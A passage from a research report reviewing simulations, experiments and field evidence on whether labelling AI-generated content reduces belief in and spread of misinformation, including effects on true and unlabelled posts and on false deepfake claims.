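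The model doesn't include a disclosure duty. Labels might raise L₁ by making false information easier to trace to its maker, but someone would have to measure how much. *Evolutionary Game Analysis of AI-Generated Disinformation Governance on UGC Platforms* (2026) uses a similar model, with platforms in place of AI companies, and also finds that rewards and penalties can push everyone towards good behaviour. It takes the spread of disinformation as given, so it can't show whether labels would slow that spread.

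### A simulation that could isolate disclosure

Some simulations have tested labels separately. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI agents, describes one in which language models played social media users with different ages, genders and personalities. Publicly labelling information with accuracy scores reduced the spread of misinformation, and so did blocking certain influencers. Encouraging users to comment made no significant difference. But users can judge from an accuracy score whether to believe a post, which they cannot do from an AI label. *MOSAIC* (2025) similarly compares fact-checking by the community, by third parties and by both together.

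To test disclosure of AI use, a simulation would have to track whether AI made a post separately from whether the post is false, because the label would depend on the first and the harm on the second. The feed would need true AI-made posts and false posts made without AI, like the old landslide footage that people passed off as the Nepal disaster. Without both, the simulation would assume that the label distinguishes false posts from true ones.

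The simulated viewers would then need a decision to make, such as whether to evacuate, buy emergency supplies or send money to an appeal. The loss would be the harm caused by their mistakes, any harm to honest creators, and the cost of labelling. It should not include the share of true content or the number of labels, because then a policy could score well without helping anyone.

Researchers could run the same posts and viewers through four versions of a simulation: no policy, disclosure alone, penalties alone, and both. All four are necessary because the combined effect may differ from the sum of the separate effects. In the simplified model above, strong disclosure cuts the final loss from 2 to 0 when there are no fines, but does not reduce it further when fines have already removed the fakes. Repeating each version many times would show whether the differences were larger than chance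 alone would produce.

Experiments and audits could supply most of the values. Rijsbosch and colleagues' figure of about one third is a starting point for coverage of deepfakes. The simulation should include both missed detections and false alarms, since *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* reports that platforms there miss AI videos and wrongly flag human creators. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), an experiment with a probability sample of British adults, is one source for viewers' reactions to a label. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* showed 877 Germans a mix of AI-made and other posts to test whether labels also change how people see unlabelled posts.

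A simulation should also let creators respond to transparency requirements. Some would disclose their use of AI, some would stop using it, and some would strip the provenance data or switch to misleading real footage. The simulated creators should have different motives, since a penalty that deters ordinary creators may not deter determined fakers.

The finished simulation would still need to be tested against events that its designers hadn't used to build it, such as what happened to sharing on a platform after it introduced labels. *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (2025) argues for this kind of testing because a simulation's findings are valid only to the extent that it matches reality. Even in *MOSAIC*, whose designers compared its agents with real users, misinformation spread more slowly among the agents than it commonly does among people. Such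 an error would matter because a label that arrives an hour late may do some good when misinformation spreads slowly but almost none at the speed of a real feed.

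## Experiments on belief in labelled content

Simulations have to assume how viewers react to a label, but experiments can measure it. Researchers randomly assign people to see the same post with or without a label, so the label is the only systematic difference between the groups. The results depend heavily on what the researchers ask. People usually rate a post as slightly less accurate if it carries an AI label, but a labelled argument changes their minds about as much as an unlabelled one. A fake confession also still makes them suspect the supposed culprit, even after a warning.

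### Misleading images

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, tested labels on images that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated and misleading. They ran two online experiments in late 2023, with 3,223 and 4,356 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post, either unlabelled or with a small banner below the image. After a distraction task, participants rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

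Labels reduced belief by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.29) and 0.25 in the second (0.17 to 0.33). A standard deviation is a measure of how much people's answers vary. The effect differed somewhat between labels:

| Label | Experiment | Change in belief (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI-Generated" | First | −0.14 | −0.24 to −0.03 |
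| "False" | First | −0.23 | −0.33 to −0.12 |
| "Manipulated" | First | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.16 |
| Altered and could mislead | Second | −0.28 | −0.38 to −0.18 |
| AI-generated and could mislead | Second | −0.34 | −0.44 to −0.24 |

In the first experiment, the "AI-Generated" label, which is closest to what the big platforms use, had a significantly smaller effect than "Manipulated". Its effect was also smaller than that of "False", but that difference could be due to chance. The second experiment included hybrid labels, which described both how the image was made and its potential to mislead. These had sizeable effects, but the two messages did not reinforce each other.

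These effects are modest. If half of viewers would believe an unlabelled fake and belief follows a bell curve, the "AI-Generated" label would lower that share to about 44%, and the strongest hybrid label to about 37%. The toy calculation earlier in this report assumed a bigger drop, averaging 16.5 points among everyone who sees a labelled fake. If platforms label a third of fakes, Wittenberg and colleagues' results imply that overall belief in fakes would fall by 2 to 4 points, compared with 5.5 in the toy calculation.

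These experiments used only misleading images, so any loss of belief was an improvement. They cannot show whether labels made people more discerning or just more doubtful of anything labelled.

### A news article about basic income

In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt describe a mid-2024 experiment in which they showed 3,861 British adults a news article about a universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For about half, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence stating that ChatGPT had generated the report. The participants came from a panel recruited from randomly chosen postal addresses, so the averages should be a better guide to the British public than those from the many experiments in this field that rely on online survey volunteers.

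The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range (p < 0.001; chance alone would very rarely produce so large a difference). Interest in the policy fell by 0.096 points on a four-point scale (p < 0.01). Support for a basic income (−0.022 on a five-point scale, p = 0.62) and general concern about online misinformation barely changed.

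Part of the loss in perceived accuracy may come from unfamiliarity with generative AI. Half of the participants read a short explanation of the technology and its growing use in news before they saw the article. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points less in this group, which implies a penalty of roughly 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it. Among those who got the explanation, 53% had heard little or nothing about generative AI or were unsure. Far more people use AI now, so the penalty may have shrunk since.

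The result for policy support is weaker evidence than it looks. All participants read an article and reported their support only afterwards, so the experiment cannot show whether the article persuaded anyone. If it persuaded no one, a label had no persuasive effect to reduce.

### Arguments with an AI label

Gallegos and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for people's views before and after they read a message. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, they gave 1,601 Americans an argument written by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, which concerned geoengineering, drug imports, salaries for college athletes and the liability of social media platforms. They chose topics on which few people have firm opinions because persuasion would be easier to detect. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message,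 told others that a human policy expert had written it, and told the rest nothing about the author.

The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this effect by 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. Even at the lower end of that interval, the label would have reduced the effect by less than a fifth. Messages with the AI label were about as persuasive as those with the human label (a difference of −1.04 points, from −2.89 to 0.80), though older participants reacted more negatively to the AI label. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the result.

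Gallegos and colleagues also found no significant effect on perceived accuracy, unlike Wang and colleagues. One possible reason is the word "expert", which makes the AI sound more reliable than a platform's label would. Another possible reason is that the participants came from Prolific, an online recruitment service whose users tend to know more about AI.

A newer experiment, reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), tested the EU's own label, "AI-generated", without a favourable adjective. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among those who saw the label before and during the conversation. An equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is too small to matter, ruled out a difference between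 the groups of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

Here the label gave people almost no new information, since at least 98% of participants in every group knew they were talking to an AI. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, only 31% of the unlabelled group thought that an AI had written the message, so the AI label was new information for most readers, but it still made no difference.

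Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did find that a fuller disclosure reduced persuasion. They showed another group the same label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its persuasive goal. The attitude shift fell to 6.3 points, 6.83 points less than with the label alone (95% confidence interval 4.40 to 9.26). People can apparently resist persuasion when they know someone is attempting it. But a platform can't infer a poster's intentions from a watermark, and people running a dishonest campaign would have a strong incentive to misstate them.

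Warnings about a chatbot's behaviour may change what people think of it more than how far they follow its advice. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 participants discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that flattered them. A plain AI notice did not significantly change how they saw the chatbot. Explicit warnings about flattery made it seem less objective, but had limited effect on how far people followed its advice.

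However, some evidence suggests that labels can do harm by weakening AI-written corrections of falsehoods. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes work by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly made up for it. The review also cites an experiment by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell further if they thought they were talking to a human.

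*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* reports that Huang and Wang combined 121 experiments with 53,977 participants and found only a small average difference between AI and human communicators. The two had similar effects on attitudes and behaviour, but AI had less effect on what people intended to do. This is only indirect evidence about labels, because it compares communicators rather than labelled and unlabelled versions of the same message.

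### Why knowing the source may not help

A reader can know that an AI wrote an argument and still find it convincing, because the reasons it gives don't depend on who wrote them. For example, if the same medicine costs less abroad, that is a reason for a country to allow drug imports, whether a person or an AI points it out. A reader persuaded by this has not made a mistake, and an AI label gives them no particular reason to return to their earlier view.

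The source matters more when an argument includes facts that readers cannot check, such as the foreign price of the medicine. Gallegos and colleagues corrected factual errors in their messages by hand, and they suggest that messages based on facts and logic may be especially resistant to labels. A propagandist might leave such errors in. Readers would then have more reason to be cautious about AI-written claims, but this experiment cannot show whether a label would make them more cautious.

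A recording's value as evidence depends entirely on where it came from. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a local official takes bribes, then sees a video of the official confessing, believes it is genuine, and raises the estimate to 85%. If the viewer later learns for certain that the video is a deepfake, the estimate should return to 10%, because the official never said those words.

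Labels are therefore more likely to reduce belief in fabricated events than to make arguments less persuasive. Even if platforms labelled every AI-written argument and every reader noticed the labels, they might do little to prevent mass persuasion.

### Fake confessions and accusations

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether viewers disregard a video they know to be fake. They made their own deepfakes so that no participant would have seen them before. In two experiments, with 175 and 275 Americans, a fictional official named John Carter appeared to admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. Some participants first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". A control group watched a version in which background noise covered the confession.

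Participants rated Carter's guilt from −3 ("definitely not") to 3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". In the second experiment, the average was 2.14 for people who saw the deepfake without a warning, 0.62 for those who saw it with a warning and −0.29 for the control group. The warning therefore removed about 63% of the video's effect. Warned viewers still rated his guilt 0.60 standard deviations higher than the control group did, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.14 to 1.05. In the first experiment, this difference was 0.96 (0.64 to 1.28).

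In the third experiment, 223 people in Britain watched a deepfake of a vegan influencer who appeared to confess that someone had seen her eating meat. Without a warning, 87.5% believed the story because of the video, compared with 56.0% with the warning.

About half of the participants who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it (54% in the first experiment, 45% in the second and 50% in the third). Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that transparency is not enough and that governments should consider removing or prohibiting deepfakes.

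Those figures may exaggerate how irrational people are. The analysis of participants' explanations groups "maybe", "probably" and "definitely" together, so someone who thought the video was "maybe" fake and Carter "maybe" guilty would count as relying on a known fake, even though that combination is not obviously unreasonable. In the earlier example, a viewer who thinks there is a one in five chance that the deepfake warning is mistaken should put the probability of guilt at 25%, not 10%.

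Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that the fictional setting is another difficulty. John Carter doesn't exist, so participants were judging a fictional man from a fake video, and some may have treated the confession as part of the story. The attention check could also have inflated the effect. Participants had to identify what was revealed in the video's closing seconds, so those who stopped listening after learning it was fake were likely to fail and be excluded from the results.

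Larger experiments have since confirmed that warnings work only partly. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a hit-and-run crash, and most then watched a deepfake of a woman on a podcast who claimed that a local politician had been driving. A warning that the content was "likely to be false" lowered ratings of the politician's guilt by about 0.76 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.50 in the second, going by the reported test statistics. Even so, viewers who had the warning rated the politician as significantly more guilty than people who never saw the video.

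Spearing and colleagues suggest that some people keep believing the accusation because they want a complete account of the crash, and a warning discredits the accusation without identifying another driver. If this is right, a fact-check that identifies the real driver should work better than a label. The explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not test it by offering participants an alternative culprit. They also used a fictional case, so the larger samples don't settle whether people would respond the same way to accusations against a real person.

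A fake may also leave viewers disliking its target even if they don't believe the video. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports an experiment in which fact-checks made viewers less likely to believe deepfakes of politicians but did not repair the politicians' reputations. The negative feelings had largely faded by the end of the week, but that could be too late if a video appears two days before an election.

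### Wording, detail and size

The words on a label affect what people think it means. In 2023, Epstein, Fang, Arechar and Rand studied which terms people connect with which kinds of content. According to MIT Sloan, where Rand taught at the time, people linked terms such as "AI generated" with content made using AI, and linked "deepfake" and "manipulated" with misleading content, whether or not AI had made it. This suggests that platforms should use different words to warn people about deception than to simply disclose AI use.

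Viewers don't fully distinguish between being told that content is AI-generated and being told that it is misleading. In their second experiment, Wittenberg and colleagues asked participants how much the label had helped them understand whether the content was true or false. "AI-generated" scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than "misleading", although only "misleading" is about truth. In the first experiment, however, the AI label scored slightly lower than "False".

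People may draw conclusions about accuracy partly because they overestimate what the AI did. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate, apparently because they assumed that AI had done all the work, though they didn't treat the label as a synonym for "false". *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) makes the related point that a label puts an item in a category without providing evidence about the item. The label's effect then depends on what people already think of that category. The Debrief describes an experiment with more than 400 people in which AI labels even made false science posts seem more credible.

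More detail might help people who misread short labels. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, tested this on 105 people at Cornell University, nearly all of them undergraduates. Each participant saw six AI-generated images. The shortest labels contained only the words "AI-generated", longer ones added a description and the name of the AI model, and the most detailed also included a warning that the image might not accurately represent real events.

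Participants rated the most detailed labels about 0.7 points clearer than the basic ones on a five-point scale, and about 1.1 points more informative. They also trusted the detailed labels more. But the extra detail had no significant effect on how believable the images seemed (p = 0.16), even though it included a warning about their accuracy. Subject matter made more difference, with participants rating portraits and images of mountains and animals about 0.45 points more believable than images of protests, police and robot troops.

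The sample was small, so the study could have missed a modest effect of detail. Chen and colleagues also labelled every AI image, so their results can show whether added detail helps but not whether labels work. Few of the images would have given viewers much to believe or disbelieve, since a picture of a mountain, for example, doesn't depict any particular claim.

Extra detail can also make people trust the content less. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), 40 people in a Dutch laboratory read short news articles written or edited with AI. A one-line disclosure had little effect on trust. A paragraph describing AI's role lowered both trust in the news and the share of readers who said they would subscribe, even though it stated that human editors had reviewed the article. About two-thirds of participants still preferred the detailed version.

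The most encouraging result in that study is that readers asked to see an article's source more often when they saw either disclosure. Readers who check the source learn something about the article's accuracy that they cannot learn from the label alone. However, participants always read the articles without disclosures before those with them, so the order of the sessions could explain some of the differences. The two groups used to compare short and detailed disclosures were also small.

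A label's size and position may matter more than its wording. In the Canadian experiment reported in *Human or AI?* (Lockhart and Tessono, 2025), labels covering the full screen affected trust, but small labels like those on current platforms had no meaningful effect. This fits the larger effects that Spearing and colleagues found with a warning that participants had to look at for at least five seconds. In standard deviations, their warning lowered ratings of guilt by roughly 3.5 to 5.5 times as much as the plain "AI-Generated" banner lowered belief in Wittenberg and colleagues' first experiment. However, the warning also described the content as probably false, so the larger effect cannot be attributed to its size alone.

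### From a survey to a real feed

In most of these experiments, participants had little chance to overlook the label. Prajod and colleagues told people to read the disclosure before the article. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed theirs before and throughout the conversation, and 97.8% of participants remembered it. Some of Wittenberg and colleagues' participants admitted that they had missed the banner at first, even though they were taking a survey and had only one post to look at. The effect on the average viewer would probably be smaller on Instagram and YouTube, where some labels are one or two clicks away. *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, the German experiment with a mixed set of posts, comes closer to a feed, but its participants still knew they were in a study.

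Surveys also tend to measure a single encounter with a label. When Wittenberg and colleagues collected their data in 2023, many Americans knew little about generative AI and had probably seen few labels for it. Regular users may learn to ignore labels, as critics of disclosure fear. They might also learn what the labels mean and stop discounting every labelled post, which is roughly what happened when Wang and colleagues explained generative AI beforehand. An experiment would have to follow the same people for weeks or months to find out which happens. It could also show how long a label's effect lasts, which most of these studies can't because they asked their questions within minutes.

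Participants also had little to lose by being wrong. Viewers of the bribery video rated John Carter as less suitable for public office despite the warning, but none of them had to decide how to vote. People may take more care when a mistake would cost them money, or less when a flood seems to be heading for their street and they have no time to think.

Surveys could underestimate the effect of labels. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required all participants to exchange at least two rounds of messages with the chatbot, and other researchers asked people to read or watch the whole item. On a real platform, people who dislike AI content can see the label and scroll past. A label could therefore reduce an argument's influence by reducing how many people read it, even if it doesn't make the argument less persuasive to those who do.

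## Experiments on unlabelled and truthful content

Whether labels help overall also depends on how they affect unlabelled posts and true posts that carry a label. In experiments that mix true and false posts, AI labels reduce belief in true posts that carry them and make unlabelled posts seem slightly more authentic, though it is less clear how much the second effect makes unlabelled fakes more believable.

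### A small gain for unlabelled images

The worry about unlabelled posts comes from research on fact-checking. In 2020, Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made headlines without warnings seem slightly more accurate, which they called the implied truth effect. The rise was about a third as large as the fall in belief in the flagged headlines. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* reports that the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

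In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested whether AI labels have an equivalent effect. In April 2025, they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts each in a layout like Instagram's. Six contained genuine news photographs, and six contained AI-generated or altered images that had circulated on social media. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images, chosen at random, carried a label, which read "AI-generated" in one group and "Misleading" in the other. Participants rated whether the event shown had really happened, on a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely).

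The "AI-generated" label lowered the rating of an AI image by 0.091 points, or 0.27 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.42). The "Misleading" label lowered it by 0.093 points, but the smaller text under that label also told people that the post contained AI-generated media, so the similar results don't show that wording is unimportant.

Participants who had seen labels rated unlabelled images 0.019 points higher, or 0.057 standard deviations (0.014 to 0.100). That is about a fifth of the direct effect.

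Whether this rise is harmful depends on which images it favoured. It was 0.024 points for authentic photographs, which was statistically significant, and 0.011 points for unlabelled AI images, which could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two was not significant either, and Pawelczyk and colleagues say their sample was too small to settle the question.

More trust in a real photograph is usually a benefit. Participants were too doubtful of the six authentic photographs to begin with, giving them an average rating of only about 0.63. If the two estimates are right, about four fifths of the extra trust went to authentic photographs, partly because these made up two thirds of the unlabelled images. But the fakes were not very convincing, with an average rating of about 0.27 even without a label, and better fakes might gain more trust.

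The order of the ratings may also distort the comparison. In the paper's codebook, participants count as exposed only after they have seen their first label, so the "exposed" ratings tend to come later in the survey. If people became more trusting as the survey went on, that change could look like an effect of the labels.

Larger experiments support the general finding, but they don't show that fakes benefit much. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments in which 11,044 people judged political news posts. Labelling only some of the AI content again made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* (2025) found that labelling other images caused almost no overall change in whether people thought a human had made the unlabelled AI images. It attributes this to two opposing effects. The labels implied that an unlabelled image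 was authentic, but they also made people more suspicious in general. These effects might not cancel out on a real platform, where users could get used to the labels and become less suspicious while still assuming that fakes are labelled.

### True posts with an AI label

In 2024 experiments, Altay and Gilardi found that people rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or written by a human. The effect was a third the size of that of a "false" label. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that labels on images also reduced belief in political posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true.

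Labels that lead people to doubt accurate content could cause losses. Suppose a local authority illustrates an accurate flood warning with a realistic AI picture of the expected water level. In the EU it may have to label the picture, and residents who doubt the warning because of the label could stay at home when they ought to leave.

*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb profiles, all written by humans. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust in it only when readers believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. People who disclose their use of AI might therefore lose less credibility if nearly everything carried a label.

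### The science posts that gained from a label

The science-post experiment that The Debrief described had a more alarming result. In spring 2024, 433 people in China each read eight posts that GPT-4 had written in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to X. The posts were about food safety and disease prevention, and four were accurate and four false. Some posts, chosen at random, had a red notice at the top warning that the content "was detected as being generated by AI".

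On a five-point scale, the label lowered the credibility of accurate science posts by about 0.21 points and, based on the statistical model's coefficients, raised that of false ones by about 0.71 points. Readers rated unlabelled accurate posts about 0.84 points above unlabelled false ones, but they rated labelled false posts very slightly above labelled accurate ones. The label apparently removed readers' ability to tell accurate science posts from false ones.

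The researchers suggest that readers see AI as objective, which helps false claims that seem factual, and also as cold and lacking human expertise, which hurts valid explanations. This is possible, but an account with a separate mechanism for each direction of the effect could fit almost any result.

A simpler explanation is that the notice made people less sure of their judgments. The researchers chose accurate posts that scored above 3.5 in a pretest and false posts that scored between 1.5 and 2.5, so anything that pushed ratings towards the middle would lower them for accurate posts and raise them for false ones. This wouldn't explain why the ratings of false posts moved so much further, but there were only four false posts. For the two about food, the estimated rise was about 1.05 points for a reader with average attitudes to AI, which implies a much smaller rise for the two about disease.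 One or two unusual posts could explain much of the result.

Each participant also saw both labelled and unlabelled posts, so the experiment cannot separate a label's effect on the post that carried it from its effect on other posts. About 85% of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and the researchers think Chinese audiences have more favourable attitudes to AI than Western ones. Participants with more negative attitudes to AI gave labelled false posts about food a smaller boost, but penalised accurate posts more.

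The harm to accurate posts matches the other experiments, but the boost to false ones conflicts with Altay and Gilardi's finding that a label lowered belief in both true and false headlines. The result is a good reason to test labels on science posts before relying on them, but it is not enough to expect that labels generally boost false posts.

### The four combinations

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, come closest to measuring the overall effect of labelling. They showed 24 posts to 1,354 people in the US and the EU, with six posts for each combination of true or false claim and AI-generated image or photograph. A control group saw no labels, while another group saw "AI-Generated" only on the AI images, all of which were labelled. Participants said whether they believed each post's main claim.

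The table shows the approximate share of people who believed a typical post without labels and with correct ones, calculated from the coefficients of the paper's statistical model.

| | AI image, labelled | Photograph, unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | 16% → 12%: reduces loss | 28% → 32%: adds to loss |
| True claim | 45% → 37%: adds to loss | 35% → 37%: reduces loss, if the change is real |

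The paper's own tests, which combine this group with another that saw some wrong labels, show significant changes in every cell except true claims with photographs.

In the study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, participants seem to have treated a label as a sign that a claim was false and a missing label as a sign that it was true. The researchers had hoped that labels might prompt people to think harder about whether claims were true, but participants became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Their sensitivity, which measures this ability and is 0 for guessing, fell from 0.47 to 0.41 (p = 0.046).

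The most harmful result of the implied authenticity effect is the rise in belief in false claims shown with real photographs. Pawelczyk and colleagues could not have detected this, because all their authentic photographs showed real events. People may have assumed that the platform would label anything false, or AI images may have distracted them from older forms of deception. The effect would make people more likely to believe posts like the Atami landslide video, which was passed off as footage of the Nepal disaster.

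For a feed with equal numbers of all four kinds of post, these estimates imply about 1.5 fewer correct judgments per 100 with labels than without. Real feeds have a different mix, and labels should do better where most false posts use AI images and most true ones use photographs. They should do worse in a disaster like the Nepal flood, where much of the fabricated material didn't involve AI. The harm from a wrong judgment also varies, since disbelieving an evacuation order can do more harm than believing a fake picture of a celebrity.

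The largest loss in the table, among true claims with AI images, is also the result least certain to apply to real feeds. Höltervennhoff and colleagues could not find enough real posts of this kind, so they took false posts with AI images and rewrote the captions to make them true. They expect the current harm to news to be small because most news agencies don't yet illustrate stories with realistic AI images. They also instructed participants to look for false claims, which probably made participants more suspicious than people usually are when scrolling.

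The other harmful result, increased belief in unlabelled content, may not apply to text. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that Altay and Gilardi found no such increase for unlabelled headlines.

### Missing and wrong labels

A third group in the same experiment saw images with labelling mistakes. In each category, two of the six AI images had no label and two of the six photographs wrongly had one.

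These errors removed nearly all the benefit. By the same calculation, about 16% of this group believed a typical false claim with an AI image, almost the same as in the control group. If each missing label had removed the protection only on its own post, two thirds of the benefit would have remained. The shortfall fits Höltervennhoff and colleagues' conclusion that people are more likely to fall for an unlabelled fake when other posts carry labels. It could also mean that participants who noticed mistakes stopped trusting the correct labels.

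About 42% of this group believed true claims with AI images, compared with 37% under perfect labelling, because fewer of those claims carried a label. The mistakes made no significant difference for photographs, but each participant saw only four wrongly labelled ones, so the experiment reveals little about the harm to an honest photographer whose work is mislabelled. *It Works When It Works* suggests that viewers would believe the wrong label. In its first experiment, AI labels made people think a human had been less involved, whether or not AI had made the image, but had no effect on whether people thought the images were truthful.

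Even accurate labels can look unreliable. In the group that saw only correct labels, 67% thought they had noticed unlabelled AI images, and 49% thought some photographs were wrongly labelled. The question may have prompted these answers, but platforms should expect complaints about correct labels, and they will also get justified complaints. Meta changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI Info" after users objected that it had falsely flagged their pictures.

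Asked which error was worse, 34% of participants chose missing labels and 17% chose wrong ones, while 48% considered them equally bad.

### Real recordings dismissed as fake

A politician caught on camera can falsely claim that the recording is a deepfake. Researchers call the benefit of such claims the liar's dividend. People can also doubt genuine footage that nobody has an interest in denying. In March 2026, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a "proof of life" video amid AI-related doubts about what was real, according to a New York Times report cited in the online encyclopaedia entry *Liar's dividend*.

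*Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* (Brookings) describes the largest experiments on whether politicians benefit from falsely calling true reports misinformation. Between 2020 and 2022, more than 15,000 American adults were shown reports of real political scandals, either as video or as a transcript, and then read a hypothetical response from the politician. False claims of misinformation raised support for politicians whose scandals appeared in text, including among people from other parties, but were largely ineffective when people could watch the video. The claims didn't reduce general trust in the media.

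Video may no longer offer that protection. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed people video evidence of a possible scandal, followed by either an apology from the politician or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who saw the false claim thought the politician a more able leader than those who saw the apology did. People now know more about deepfakes than they did in 2022, which might explain the change. But an apology confirms that the event happened, so it can damage a politician more than silence would. The experiment shows that a false claim can leave a politician looking like a better leader than an apology does, but it doesn't show that the claim restores the politician's reputation.

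Marquart also reports an experiment, with 788 people in its second wave, in which calling an authentic video misinformation or disinformation made it less credible for at least three days. Participants' views on the policy discussed in the video did not change. They found the milder accusation of misinformation more credible than the accusation of deliberate disinformation.

None of these experiments tested whether AI labels make false denials more or less effective. Labels might help liars by constantly reminding viewers that realistic video can be fake. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* found that its label left general concern about misinformation almost unchanged, which is some evidence against a broad effect of this kind. The greater danger is probably a wrong label on a genuine recording, which would seem to confirm the politician's story. China's "suspected"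 labels carry this risk, and Marquart's result suggests that a cautious accusation may be more believable than a blunt one.

The absence of a label could in principle rebut a false claim that real footage is fake, but only if platforms label most fakes. Suppose viewers think there is a 20% chance that a damaging video is fake. If platforms never label real footage, the absence of a label should lower that estimate to about 14% when they label a third of fakes, and to about 2% when they label 90%.

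Positive evidence that a recording is real would be more useful. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues (2024) showed 204 people videos of President Biden labelled as either real or deepfake. Participants later correctly recalled the status of 93.8% of the deepfakes and 84.2% of the real videos. Labels can therefore help people remember which footage is real, though imperfectly.

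"Verified" labels also counteracted the implied truth effect in Pennycook and colleagues' research on headlines, presumably because readers no longer assumed that every headline without a warning had passed a check. YouTube already shows a "Captured with a camera" notice when a video's Content Credentials support it. This notice could help a journalist defend a genuine recording against a politician's denial. But it would also be accurate on old footage with a false caption, and it might make it easier to accuse witnesses of lying if their phones don't attach credentials.

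## Behaviour and harm after disclosure was introduced

Researchers studying behaviour after disclosure have mostly counted likes and shares. No published study of AI labels seems to have measured fraud, votes, health or violence. The closest is a field experiment on car shoppers. Evidence about harm comes from older rules on influencer advertising, hate speech and restaurant hygiene, and none of it clearly shows that disclosure alone made people safer.

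### Engagement with labelled posts

In the largest study of engagement, *Made with AI*, Carney, Riveros and Tully (2024) compared reactions to TikTok posts from before and after the platform required creators to disclose AI-generated content. In the published version, they add eight experiments and conclude from both kinds of evidence that disclosure reduces engagement. The TikTok data covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*, a summary for marketers by Science Says. The summary reports that likes fell by 7 to 8% and comments and shares combined fell by 7%, but it doesn't separate the TikTok results from the experimental ones.

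The TikTok data show how people reacted to real posts in their own feeds, but creators may have posted different things once the rule began, or TikTok may have promoted posts differently. Random assignment removes those problems in the experiments, although the participants knew they were in a study. The result is more credible because both methods found an effect in the same direction.

The experiments also suggest why engagement fell. People thought that creators who disclosed AI use had put in 15.6% less effort, and felt 14.5% less connected to them. The penalty disappeared when the AI tool seemed to demand skill, as with Photoshop's neural filters. Carney and colleagues found that neither worries about quality nor a general dislike of AI explained the fall. People apparently gave fewer likes because they felt less connected to the creator, rather than because they suspected deception.

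Copenhagen Business School describes two online experiments with almost 700 participants in which Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer found much larger effects. The posts were either emotional, such as a travel influencer's sunset, or informative, such as an explanation of a product feature.

| Label | Emotional post | Informative post |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enhanced | 24 points lower | 13 points lower |
| AI-generated | 46 points lower | 27 points lower |

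The figures are approximate falls in emotional engagement, in percentage points, compared with a post labelled as human-made. They are based on survey responses, so comparing them with the 7% from Science Says doesn't show that TikTok users are unusually tolerant. The penalty shrank by about 13 points if people learned only afterwards that AI had enhanced an emotional post, but later disclosure didn't reduce the penalty for posts that AI had generated entirely.

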